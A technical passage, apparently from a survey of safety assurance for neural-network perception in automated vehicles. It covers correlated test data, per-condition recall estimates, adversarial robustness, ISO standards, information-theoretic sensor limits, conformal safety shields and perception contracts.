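Tests on recorded data are easier to repeat. Salay and colleagues designed their safety case so that after retraining, engineers rerun the single-frame tests and recompute the bounds above them in the argument, whose structure stays the same. This limits the work, but a team that retrains repeatedly until it passes a fixed test set is fitting the network to that set. It then needs fresh test data to find out whether the improvement is real.

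### Recorded frames and independent trials

A detector's misses tend to come in runs, so a thousand frames of one pedestrian may contain little more information than a few frames would. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and treating each frame as a separate trial could greatly overstate the evidence from a few days of testing.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much this changes the conclusions. They combined four separately trained lidar networks into one car detector that rejects a detection when the networks are too uncertain or disagree too much about the car's position. The performance target capped the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. They chose a rejection threshold that met the target in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested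 whether it also met the target in another, such as rain. The result could be yes, no or undecided.

When each frame counted as an independent trial, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite yes or no, but only 5 did when each continuous recording counted as one trial. The formula used for a perfect record, a stricter version of the 3/n rule, requires about 370 recordings without a wrong detection to show a rate below 1%. The test portion of nuScenes, one of the two public datasets used, held 67 recordings, of which about ten were in rain.

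Counting recordings instead of frames may be somewhat too strict, since a tester learns more from a drive past 50 different cars than from a drive behind one. But treating frames as independent is clearly wrong, and a safety case that reports millions of test frames should also report how many separate drives they came from and how many different people they show.

### Performance in fog, in rain and at a distance

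The frame-by-frame results are tentative for the same reason, but they suggest that a target met in one condition is often missed in another. Thresholds that Patel and Jung selected for nearby cars let through too many wrong detections at longer distances, and thresholds selected for clear weather did the same in rain, at least at a lenient limit of 10%. In one comparison, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty scores separated right from wrong detections did not get worse, so an engineer who monitored only that measure would have missed the change.

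At the stricter 1% limit on false detections, every transferred threshold that passed had rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector can keep false detections rare by reporting almost nothing, so a limit on them is of little use to a safety case without a limit on misses as well.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to record misses separately for each situation. Engineers divide the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and time of day. For each combination of conditions, they estimate the detector's success rate and the uncertainty in that estimate, and update both as results come in from tests or from a detector that runs without controlling the car. If a miss has an 80% probability of having occurred in rain and a 20% probability of having occurred in dry conditions, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the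 record for dry conditions. It then weights the situations by how often they occur to give an overall figure.

In a simulation with known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true values over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a camera-based detector on the public BDD100K driving dataset:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
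| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 |

The overall figure of 0.65 looks precise because it is based on nearly 25,000 people, but it doesn't show how the detector performs in fog. The fog result is based on only 22 people, so it is very uncertain. The method's probability distribution puts the true recall anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.44, and the uncertainty would be greater still if some of those people appeared in the same image. Herd and colleagues suggest keeping the car out of such conditions or collecting more data there. Even the top of the fog range is well below the clear-weather figure, so the car should be kept out of fog before more data is collected.

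Keeping a separate record for each situation also multiplies the amount of testing. Ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 situations. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of them would take more than 3 million independent trials, and some situations are too rare for anyone to collect enough trials. Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method gives old results the same weight as new ones, so records from before a retraining would still count. It cannot cover situations that nobody has defined. It also counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as a visible one directly ahead, as average precision does. Engineers could combine the method with Salay and colleagues' approach and record only dangerous runs of misses in each situation, but these are much rarer than single misses, so each record would take longer to fill.

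### Small changes that flip a label

A classifier's label can change between two almost identical frames, as in Burton's example of the pedestrian and the road sign. People can also cause such failures deliberately with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's output.

An imperceptible change to an image can have a large effect because many tiny shifts add up. Gauerhof and colleagues' camera produces images of 1280 by 960 pixels, which with three colours makes n = 3.7 million values. Suppose that, for small changes, the network's pedestrian score moves by w for each step in any one value. An attacker who shifts every value by one step out of 256, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by nw. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically change the score by only about √n × w, which is smaller by a factor of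 √n, or about 1,900. Real networks respond less evenly than this, but the calculation shows why testing with random noise can miss an adversarial weakness entirely.

On the road, an attacker usually has to alter the scene, for instance with a printed pattern, and the pattern has to work from many distances and angles. If a car's tracker tolerates eight misses, changing the label in one frame does little harm. A pattern that keeps working as the car approaches is much more serious because it causes a miss in every frame, and the binomial calculations leave out this correlation between misses.

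The 3/n rule does not bound the failure rate under attack. It applies only to inputs that arrive in the same proportions as in the tests, and an attacker chooses inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues ran no adversarial tests, and gave this as one reason why they could not show that their data met the requirement on faults. Pai proposes reserving part of the permitted error rate for failures caused by abnormal inputs. This could work for glare or a worn lens, because engineers can estimate how often these occur, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often someone will attack a car. A safety case has to either address attacks in a separate security argument or show that the car stays safe even when the label is wrong.

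### What the standards require

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately even though nothing in it has broken, such as a pedestrian detector's failure in fog. Patel and Jung explain that the standard requires a driving function's remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Developers must also evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances that can cause hazardous behaviour. The standard includes an example of a statistical argument, but the example assumes a single environment.

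Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, if an AI component meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, developers must identify the limitation and report it to the engineers responsible for the larger system. In Herd and colleagues' example, the detector's poor result in fog would have to reach the people who decide when the car may drive. ISO/PAS 8800 also treats nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence between the two sets.

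Neither document prescribes a numerical error rate for a detector, nor does AMLAS. Manufacturers set a criterion for the vehicle and derive the detector's limits from it, so two manufacturers could follow the same standard and arrive at different limits. This is understandable, because the tolerable miss rate depends on the vehicle's speed, brakes and tracking, but compliance therefore does not show that a detector is accurate enough.

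Civil aviation attaches probabilities to the severity of failures, as in Pai's example, but for conventional software it relies on the rigour of the development process instead of a failure rate. Pai therefore had to justify giving a neural network a failure probability at all. He argues that a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often the images it gets wrong occur in operation.

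## How much sensor information a safe action needs: the Princeton bounds

Tests on recorded drives measure how often a particular classifier is wrong. They do not show whether a better classifier could succeed with the same sensors, because the readings may not contain what the car needs to know. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022), Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, then at Princeton University, showed how to calculate an upper limit on a robot's performance from its sensor and task alone. The limit holds for every possible program, whatever its size or training. Their motivating example was the dispute between Tesla, which favours cameras alone, and Waymo, which combines several kinds of sensor. They wanted to know whether relying on cameras alone limits how low a car's collision rate can go.

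### One decision and one reading

In the simplest case the robot makes a single decision. The world is in some state s, the sensor delivers an observation o, and the robot chooses an action that earns a reward between 0 and 1. The analyst supplies the probability of each state, the probability of each observation in each state (the sensor model), and the reward for each action in each state. The ceiling depends on two quantities calculated from these:

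- R⊥, the blind reward, is the best average reward for a robot that ignores its sensor and always takes the same action.
- I(o; s) is the mutual information between the observation and the state, in bits.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the road half the time, and the car can brake or proceed. The reward is 1 for braking at an obstacle or proceeding on a clear road, and 0 otherwise. A car that always brakes is right half the time, so R⊥ = 0.5. The sensor reports "obstacle" or "clear" and is wrong 5% of the time in both cases. The uncertainty about the road is 1 bit before the reading. The reading reduces it to −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the sensor supplies about 0.71 bits.

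To get from bits to reward, Majumdar and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary one whose readings have no connection with the world. The imaginary robot can do no better than R⊥. The real robot's situation differs from the imaginary one's by I(o; s), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. By the data-processing inequality, no program can widen that difference, so the two robots' rewards cannot differ by more than it allows. If the real robot's average reward R is above R⊥, it must satisfy

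R log₂(R/R⊥) + (1 − R) log₂((1 − R)/(1 − R⊥)) ≤ I(o; s).

The left side of the inequality is zero when R = R⊥ and grows as R rises. The ceiling is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. The result tightens the generalised Fano inequality, which relates the information in an observation to the lowest possible error of a guess based on it.

In the braking example, the left side reaches 0.71 bits at R = 0.95, so the reward can be at most 0.95. A car that does what the sensor indicates achieves this. The earlier form of the inequality divides I(o; s) + log₂(1 + R⊥) by log₂(1/(1 − R⊥)). Here that gives a bound of 1.30, which adds no constraint because the reward cannot exceed 1.

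### Task-relevant information

The ceiling rises with the blind reward as well as with the sensor's information, because a robot that can do well blind needs little from its sensor. Suppose the car in the example can also creep forward at walking pace, which earns a reward of 0.97 in either state. A blind car that always creeps then does better than one that relies on the sensor to choose between braking and proceeding. How much sensor information a car needs therefore depends on its task, including the actions available to it.

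Majumdar and colleagues call their ceiling the task-relevant information potential, though it is a reward, not a number of bits. It depends on all the information the observation gives about the state as the analyst has defined it, including information irrelevant to the task. Suppose the analyst adds to the state whether the nearest parked car is red, with even odds, and fits a sensor that detects the colour perfectly but gives no information about the road. This sensor supplies 1 bit, so the formula gives a ceiling of 1, although the car still cannot do better than 0.5.

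In general, the formula sets no limit once I(o; s) reaches log₂(1/R⊥), which is 1 bit in this example. A street camera easily exceeds that if the state includes the whole scene. To get a useful limit, the analyst has to exclude from the state anything that cannot affect the reward, and a safety case that relies on the result should justify each exclusion. Excluding something that does affect the reward, such as ice on the road, would make the calculation wrong.

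### From one decision to many

A car makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes what its sensors detect next. To extend the ceiling to a series of decisions, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last, where the one-step formula applies. For the decision before it, they suppose that the robot acts without its sensor at that step but can use it afterwards, which gives a provisional total. They then use the formula to raise this total by the most that the current sensor reading could add. To keep the total between 0 and 1 for the formula, they divide it by the number of remaining steps and multiply it back afterwards. They repeat this back to the first step, for every sequence of actions the robot might have taken.

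The ceiling becomes looser with more steps. Suppose the braking example lasts two steps, with the road in the same state throughout and a fresh, independent reading at each step. The ceiling for the second step is 0.95. For the first step, the provisional total is 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45, or 0.725 a step, and 0.71 bits are more than enough to raise that average to 1, so the method gives a ceiling of 2, the maximum possible reward. Majumdar and colleagues sometimes get a lower ceiling by applying the method only to the early steps and assuming a perfect reward afterwards, which gives 1.95 here. The car can achieve at most 1.90, because it can only guess when its two readings disagree.

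Checking every sequence also limits how many steps ahead the method can cover. A robot choosing among nine speeds at each of five steps has 59,049 possible sequences. With fifty steps, or five seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the number of sequences has 48 digits. The method also requires a finite list of actions, but a car can turn its wheel to any angle.

### Three robot tasks

The first test was a standard puzzle with five positions in a row, the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot starts anywhere except in the lava and moves left or right for five steps. It earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. The fixed plan "left, right, right" needs no sensor, reaches the goal from every starting position and scores 3.425 on average. With a sensor that reports positions at random, the calculated ceiling was 3.5, very close to the fixed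 plan's score. A robot that knew its exact position from the start would average 4.1, so even perfect sensing adds less than 0.7.

The puzzle is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check the ceiling at other levels of sensor accuracy. They also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other measures of how much two distributions differ. Total variation gave lower ceilings than the alternatives when the sensor was inaccurate. All of these ceilings are valid, so an analyst can calculate several and use the lowest.

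In the second task, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball. No plan that ignores the sensor works well, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. The researchers compared the ceiling with the score of a conventional controller that filtered the noisy readings and planned ahead. With a perfect sensor, the controller scored higher than the ceiling for a sensor whose horizontal error had a standard deviation of half a metre, which proves that no software could fully make up for that much noise.

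The third task is closest to driving. A robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and picks one of ten paths. Its depth sensor measures distance along a set of rays, with random error and occasional complete misses. With five rays, no program could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, while a small neural network with fifty rays did so about 86% of the time. The network also did better with a sensor range of 1.5 metres than any program could with 0.9 metres.

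The third ceiling holds with only 95% confidence because the researchers estimated its inputs from 20,000 simulated courses. The standard formula for the sampling margin would add about 0.009 to the estimated blind reward, and they used a slightly tighter formula. A margin of this size matters little when comparing 0.79 with 0.86, but it is far too large for a safety claim about one crash in millions of decisions.

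### Ruling out a sensor

A safety case can use the ceiling to reject a design. If the claim requires 0.99 and the ceiling is 0.95, retraining cannot close the gap, and the developers have to change the sensor, the operational design domain or the available actions. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a choice between two actions, where sensor noise sets a minimum loss for every decision rule, whatever its capacity. Actuator noise sets another minimum, because the machine must choose its command before the disturbance occurs.

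The rejection depends on the sensor model, which Majumdar and colleagues assume is accurate. If the analyst forgets that mud can cover the lens, the model overstates how much information the sensor provides, and the ceiling comes out too high. It is still a true ceiling, but a sensor that should be rejected may pass. If the model exaggerates the noise, the ceiling may be too low, and an adequate sensor may be rejected.

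For tasks with continuous states and readings, the method also needs a formula for the probability density of any reading in any state. Engineers have such formulas for simple range finders, but nobody has one for the millions of pixel values a camera might record on a given street, so the question about Tesla and Waymo remains open.

### The 2026 bound

After moving to the Georgia Institute of Technology, Pacelli worked on a second weakness, which is that the 2022 method measures the sensor's information as if nobody were steering. A position reading reveals less when good steering already keeps the car close to where it should be. If the car's position and the sensor's error are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 metres and 1 metre, a reading carries about 3.3 bits. If good steering reduces the position's standard deviation to about half a metre, the same reading carries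 about 0.16 bits. The 2022 method would use the larger figure and set the ceiling too high.

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, work with costs instead of rewards, so their result is a floor under the average cost. For each blind plan, they calculate

F = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−β × cost)],

where E is the average over random disturbances and β is a positive number. When β is close to zero, F is the plan's average cost. As β grows, F gives more weight to the cheapest outcomes. The lowest F among all blind plans, minus I/β, is a floor for every controller whose sensor supplies information I (in natural units, of which 1 bit is about 0.69). The analyst can try different values of β and keep the highest floor.

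Pacelli and Theodorou then link the information to the cost. Achieving a low cost requires keeping the car close to its target, which limits how much the sensor can reveal. They therefore guess a cost, calculate the most information the sensor could provide at that cost, and then calculate the lower bound on cost that this information implies. They adjust the guess until it equals the bound, and prove that exactly one value does so. Their method also allows unbounded costs and continuous controls, neither of which the 2022 method could handle.

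They first tested the lower bound on a simple linear system whose lowest possible cost is known. The bound was more than half of that cost when the sensor noise was about 2, and more than 80% when it was about 10. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the sensor readings were mostly noise in both cases. The state would wander by only about 0.32 without any control, and with such noisy sensors even the best controller does little better than one with no sensor.

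In a simulation of a car following a figure of eight, with much more accurate position readings, the floor was about 10% of the cost that a practical controller achieved. The best possible cost could be anywhere between the two. The version that used information from the uncontrolled car gave a negative floor, which is useless because the cost cannot be negative. The new method is an improvement, but it still leaves a wide gap when sensors are good, as a car's would be. Its numerical results also lack the statistical guarantee of the 2022 method, because they depend on a constant that Pacelli and Theodorou estimated from a finite sample.

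### Information the classifier fails to use

Passing the test does not show that a car is safe. Suppose a classifier processes the readings of the 5%-error sensor and reverses one in ten of them at random. The car then acts correctly in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. The ceiling is still 0.95, because it describes the sensor, not the classifier.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain the difference with intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, since unlimited computing power could decipher it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it. Similarly, an image may contain everything needed to identify a pedestrian, but in a form that a particular network cannot use.

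They define usable information relative to a family V of models, such as all networks of a certain design:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error that any model in the family can achieve without the data X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. Error is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, for example when someone decrypts a message or an early layer of a network turns pixels into outlines. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) expresses usable information as the percentage of the available information that a given family of models can extract.

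Even this measure describes the best model in the family, and training may produce a much worse one. To apply the Princeton formula to the trained classifier, an engineer can treat its label as the observation. In the example, the labels carry about 0.42 bits, which lowers the ceiling to 0.86. But this calculation requires the classifier's error rate, which has to come from tests, where correlated frames and rare conditions cause problems.

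### Rare hazards

Mutual information is an average over all moments, which makes it a poor measure of risk. Suppose a hazard is present in one moment out of 10,000. The uncertainty about whether it is present is

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits.

A perfect hazard detector would therefore supply only 0.0015 bits per moment on average. A detector that reports whether the nearest parked car is red could supply nearly 700 times as much, even though the car's colour has no bearing on safety and missing the hazard may kill someone.

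The ceiling has the same weakness. A car that always proceeds is right 99.99% of the time, so R⊥ = 0.9999, and the formula stops setting any limit once the sensor supplies log₂(1/0.9999), or about 0.00014 bits, of information. A sensor that detects only 11% of hazards and never raises a false alarm supplies that much, so the formula would give it a ceiling of 1. Assigning an enormous penalty to a death, as the 2026 method allows, does not fix this by itself. Given the same information, the method's floor falls to zero or below at the same threshold, because a car that proceeds blindly incurs no penalty in nearly every moment.

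One remedy is to weight the moments by how much harm an error would do. In 1968, Belis and Guiasu proposed an information measure weighted by utility, and *Note—Disutility as a Probability* shows that ordinary information theory can express it by treating the harms as if they were probabilities. If each hazardous moment counts 9,999 times as much as a clear one, the two states have equal total weight. The uncertainty rises from 0.0015 bits to 1 bit, and the calculation is then the same as in the braking example.

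For the 5%-error sensor, the ceiling of 0.95 now means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must total at least 10%. A car that follows the sensor misses one hazard in 20 and brakes needlessly about 500 times for every hazard it meets. If it acts on a single reading, it can halve its misses only by braking in more than half of all clear moments. The safety case would have to justify the weight of 9,999, which is a judgement about how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one collision.

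However, weighting does not add data about the hazard. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. For the unweighted hazard, if the models may give probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing an error within 0.0015 bits with 95% confidence would take more than 2 billion independent samples by their bound. The bound is conservative, and fewer samples might be enough in practice. But an error of 0.0015 bits is as large as the entire uncertainty about the hazard, so even that many samples would not guarantee that we could distinguish a perfect detector from a useless one.

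## An aircraft taxiing by camera: choosing actions that are safe under every plausible reading

Even when a sensor supplies enough information for a task, a classifier can be wrong about any given image. To allow for this, the classifier can report several possible states instead of one, and the controller can choose an action that is safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway's centreline.

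A small wheeled robot takes the aircraft's place in the simulator. For each image, a neural network classifies the robot's distance from the centreline into one of five ranges and its heading into one of three, giving 15 possible states. At every step the robot moves forward and the controller chooses to go straight, left or right. The robot fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. To account for wind and actuator errors, the team's model replaces one command in ten with one of the other two.

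A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions before the controller can take them. The team began with one for a robot whose state is always known. For each state s and action a, they calculated the probability of failing within five steps after taking a, assuming the best possible choices from then on. The shield permits a if this probability is at most λ, a limit the team set at 10%, 20% or 30%. A(s) is the set of actions the shield permits in state s.

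### Building a prediction set

A real robot does not know its state, so the team used conformal prediction to turn the network's single answer into a prediction set, a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. The standard method has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. The team set aside 15% of its 5,500 images, or 825.
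2. Give each image a score for how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true state.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With α = 1%, the position is 826 × 0.99 = 817.7, which rounds up to 818, so the threshold is the 818th lowest of the 825 scores. If that score is 0.97, the prediction set contains every state that the network gives a probability of at least 3%. The set might contain one state for a clear image and four for a blurred one.

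If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 826 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the lowest 818 is 818/826, or just over 99%. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets. The reasoning depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new one is equally likely.

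The 99% is also an average over all images. If one rare situation makes up 1% of the images, the network's sets can miss the true state in every one of those images and still meet the guarantee, provided they never miss it elsewhere.

### What the shield permits

For a prediction set S, the shield permits only the actions that are safe in every state in the set:

permitted(S) = ⋂ A(s), taken over every s in S.

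If S contains the true state, every permitted action is safe in that state, to within the limit λ.

Sometimes no command is safe under every plausible reading of the image. Suppose the robot is at the far left edge of the taxiway and its heading is unclear from the image. If it points left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left takes it past the heading limit, so it has to turn right. If it points right, turning further right takes it past the limit, and only the other two commands are safe. No command is safe in both cases, so Scarbro and colleagues call the robot stuck.

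They compared this shield with one that used only the network's single best answer, over runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage 1 − α from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made the robot fail less often but get stuck more often, because fewer actions are safe under every reading in a larger set. At 95% the robot seldom got stuck and could complete more runs than with the simpler shield, but at the higher settings it completed fewer. Part of the drop in failures at those settings occurred because robots that got stuck ended their runs early and had fewer steps in which to leave the taxiway.

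Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give rates for other shields on a version of the taxiing problem, using error rates from a taxiing network. Most of these shields calculate a probability for each state from the network's labels, and permit an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability β. Each shield controlled 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. At the settings with the fewest failures, the results were:

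| Information the shield uses | Failed | Got stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current label only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All labels so far, with a single estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All labels so far, with a range for each error rate | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Another shield, from earlier research, blocked any action that was unsafe in any state consistent with the labels so far, however unlikely that state was. It stopped almost every run at the first step. The intersection rule becomes this restrictive when S has to include every possible state, so conformal prediction leaves out unlikely states and accepts an error rate α in return. Even the best shield in the table failed in a quarter of its runs, so these methods cannot make up for a network that is wrong this often.

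### One object, three readings, four actions

A road example shows how the available actions affect how much a vehicle needs a correct label. A car is travelling at 50 km/h when its sensors report something low in the lane 25 metres ahead. It might be a crouching person, an empty bag or a false detection. The car can proceed, slow gently, brake hard or swerve onto the verge. Nobody is close behind, and the car can stop in about 21 metres, assuming the half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking used earlier. Swerving could make the car lose control, so it is acceptable only to avoid hitting a person.

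| True state | Proceed | Slow | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Empty bag | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Clear lane | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

If the car could only proceed or slow, A(person) would be empty. The car would then have an assured action only when the prediction set excluded a person, so its safety would depend entirely on the classifier. If the car can also brake, it can be safe without telling the three states apart. Braking is safe in all three, so it belongs to the intersection for every possible S. It is safe even if the set contains only "empty bag" and the object is a person.

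The car still has to tell a bag from a person to keep moving. When the prediction set S contains only the bag and the clear lane, the shield also permits the car to proceed. Proceeding then relies on S containing the true state. A safety case can therefore claim that the car brakes for anything in its lane and accept the needless stops. If the car is to drive over bags, the case needs evidence that S rarely leaves out a person who is there.

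Adding an action can never shrink the intersection. For S = {person, bag}, the permitted set is {brake} whether or not the car can swerve. But the new action can cause a problem if engineers use it to justify another change, such as raising the speed to 65 km/h because the car can swerve around people. At that speed, the stopping distance is about 32 metres, and a car that brakes at 25 metres hits the person at about 36 km/h. Braking is no longer safe for a person, which leaves A(person) = {swerve}. Swerving is unsafe for a bag, so the intersection for {person, bag} is empty.

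Now, if the classifier labels a person as a bag, the car drives into them, and if it labels a bag as a person, the car leaves the road unnecessarily. The car has as many actions as before, but it no longer has one that is safe in every state.

When the intersection is empty, the machine has no assured action. Some earlier shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available, but even that one may be very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues instead used a fixed limit and ended the run when the robot was stuck. They suggest that a real system might then take another reading, go straight, halt or alert a human operator. Going straight needs its own justification, because the shield has rejected it for at least one state in the set. Halting is more promising, but it was not one of the three commands in the model. If halting is acceptable in every situation the machine may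 be in, it is a safe default action, and adding it ensures that the intersection is never empty. Some machines have no such action, because stopping can also do harm.

### From one step to a whole trip

At ten decisions a second, one minute of taxiing takes 600 steps. If the prediction set misses the true state with probability 1% at each step, adding the probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one miss:

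600 × 0.01 = 6.

This bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If they all occur together on the same bad trips, it could be as low as 1%. The guarantee for a single step is compatible with both cases.

A miss does not always cause harm. If S contains only "empty bag" and the lane is in fact clear, driving on is still safe. The risk of harm is therefore lower than the risk of a miss, but engineers would have to measure separately what share of misses lead to an unsafe action, because conformal prediction does not provide it.

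They could also choose a much smaller α. Keeping the sum for 600 steps to 1% requires α = 1/60,000. The method would then need at least 59,999 calibration images, because with fewer the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list. Successive frames from one drive would not count as that many images. With 825 images, the smallest usable α is 1/826, or about 0.12%. Lowering α also enlarges the prediction sets, so the machine would get stuck more often.

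Uncertain motion adds to the risk even when perception is perfect. For a robot that always knows its state and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, the bound is 96%. They give an example that reaches the bound, so no general proof can lower it. They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

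Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee over multiple steps for their shield that uses ranges of error rates. If a permitted action is truly safe with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the machine in its safe states with probability at least γ, then the machine stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This holds if the true error rates lie within the ranges estimated from the data. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guarantee is 36% for 20 steps and nearly zero for 600. They acknowledge that the bound can become meaningless over long runs even when the machine is usually safe in simulation. A safe default action avoids the problem whenever the machine uses it, because its safety does not depend on the prediction set.

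### When deployment differs from calibration

Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway. A controller that follows the centreline visits the same states in different proportions, which Scarbro and Mangal call control-based shift. Suppose the prediction sets miss the true state in 0.5% of images near the centre and 5% near the edge. If a tenth of the calibration images come from near the edge, the overall miss rate is 0.95% and the 99% guarantee appears to hold. On a windy day that pushes the aircraft towards the edge half the time, the miss rate rises to 2.75%, although the network and the images from each position are the same.

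Recalibrating on images from the shielded robot's own runs might help, but it changes the shield, which changes where the robot goes. Scarbro and colleagues propose repeating the cycle but have not tested whether it converges. Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate the error rates separately for each state, so how often the robot visits each state no longer matters. Their calculation still treats successive errors in the same state as independent. If one shadow on the taxiway causes several wrong labels in a row, the shield becomes far too confident in the wrong state.

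Separate error rates also do not help when the rates themselves change, for example in fog or after someone replaces the camera. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, measured such a change on a real quadcopter that locates a landing pad by camera. They trained a network on 5,000 measurements to output an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. They then increased the camera's buffer size, which made the images lag further behind the drone's movements:

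| Camera buffer size | Ellipsoids that missed the pad's true position |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

Each test used only about 300 measurements, which is too few to establish a rate as low as 0.19%. But the rise to 11%, which a single software setting caused, is far too large to be chance.

Engineers often try to catch such changes with a detector of unfamiliar input, which compares each new image, or the network's internal values for it, with the training or calibration data and raises a flag when they differ too much. The monitor on Audi's waypoint network worked this way. Such detectors can help with fog, snow or a dirty lens, which visibly change the image. They are much less likely to detect the quadcopter's camera lag, because each late image looks normal. Control-based shift is just as hard to detect from single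 images, since every image is familiar and only the proportions have changed. A check on timestamps could reveal the lag, and a running count of estimated states could reveal the changed proportions, but engineers have to anticipate each problem to build the check for it.

Engineers also know the detector's false-alarm rate better than its miss rate. They can set the false-alarm rate by ranking scores on familiar images, as in conformal prediction, but they have no representative sample of unanticipated conditions from which to set the miss rate. Success at detecting fog and snow in test images is only weak evidence that the detector would flag an overturned lorry.

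The machine also has to act on a flag. A flag means that the prediction set S is unreliable, so the only justifiable action is one that is safe in every state, including those outside S. Without such an action, the detector can flag the problem but the machine has no assured response. Even with one, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means about six needless flags in a 600-step trip. The detector therefore fixes part of the calibration problem, mainly for machines that can stop safely and tolerate needless stops.

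### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois takes a different approach, in which the perception system has to meet a written specification called a perception contract. For each true state x, the contract M lists the set M(x) of outputs that the perception system may produce. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment the contract covers, the actual output belongs to M(x).
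- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the machine within a chosen region of safe states.

Engineers can often prove correctness mathematically because it depends on the controller and the machine's motion. Since conformance depends on the trained network, they can only test it on data. Separating the two helps a safety case because engineers then know exactly what the tests of the network have to show.

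The state x is unknown while the machine is running, so the machine needs the inverse, which is the set of states that could have produced the output it received. The quadcopter's ellipsoid approximates this set. Sun and colleagues let the drone land only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Otherwise the drone flew closer, to the near surface of the ellipsoid, and measured again as its safe default action. It landed safely at all 10 pad positions, while a version that treated every estimate as correct succeeded at only one. Sun and colleagues note that new measurements are not necessarily more accurate, so the drone is not guaranteed to land.

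In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply the inverse contract to a simulated car that keeps to its lane behind another vehicle. Their software finds the riskiest state in the set and responds as if it were the true one. Their proof assumes that any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. In the notation used earlier, A(riskier) is a subset of A(less risky), so the intersection is the set of safe actions for the riskiest state.

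This works well for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for the shortest possible distance is also enough for a longer one. Lane position is more difficult. If the set includes both the left and right edges of the lane, steering right is safe at the left edge but unsafe at the right, although both states are equally risky. The assumption then fails, and there may be no action that is safe in every state in the set.

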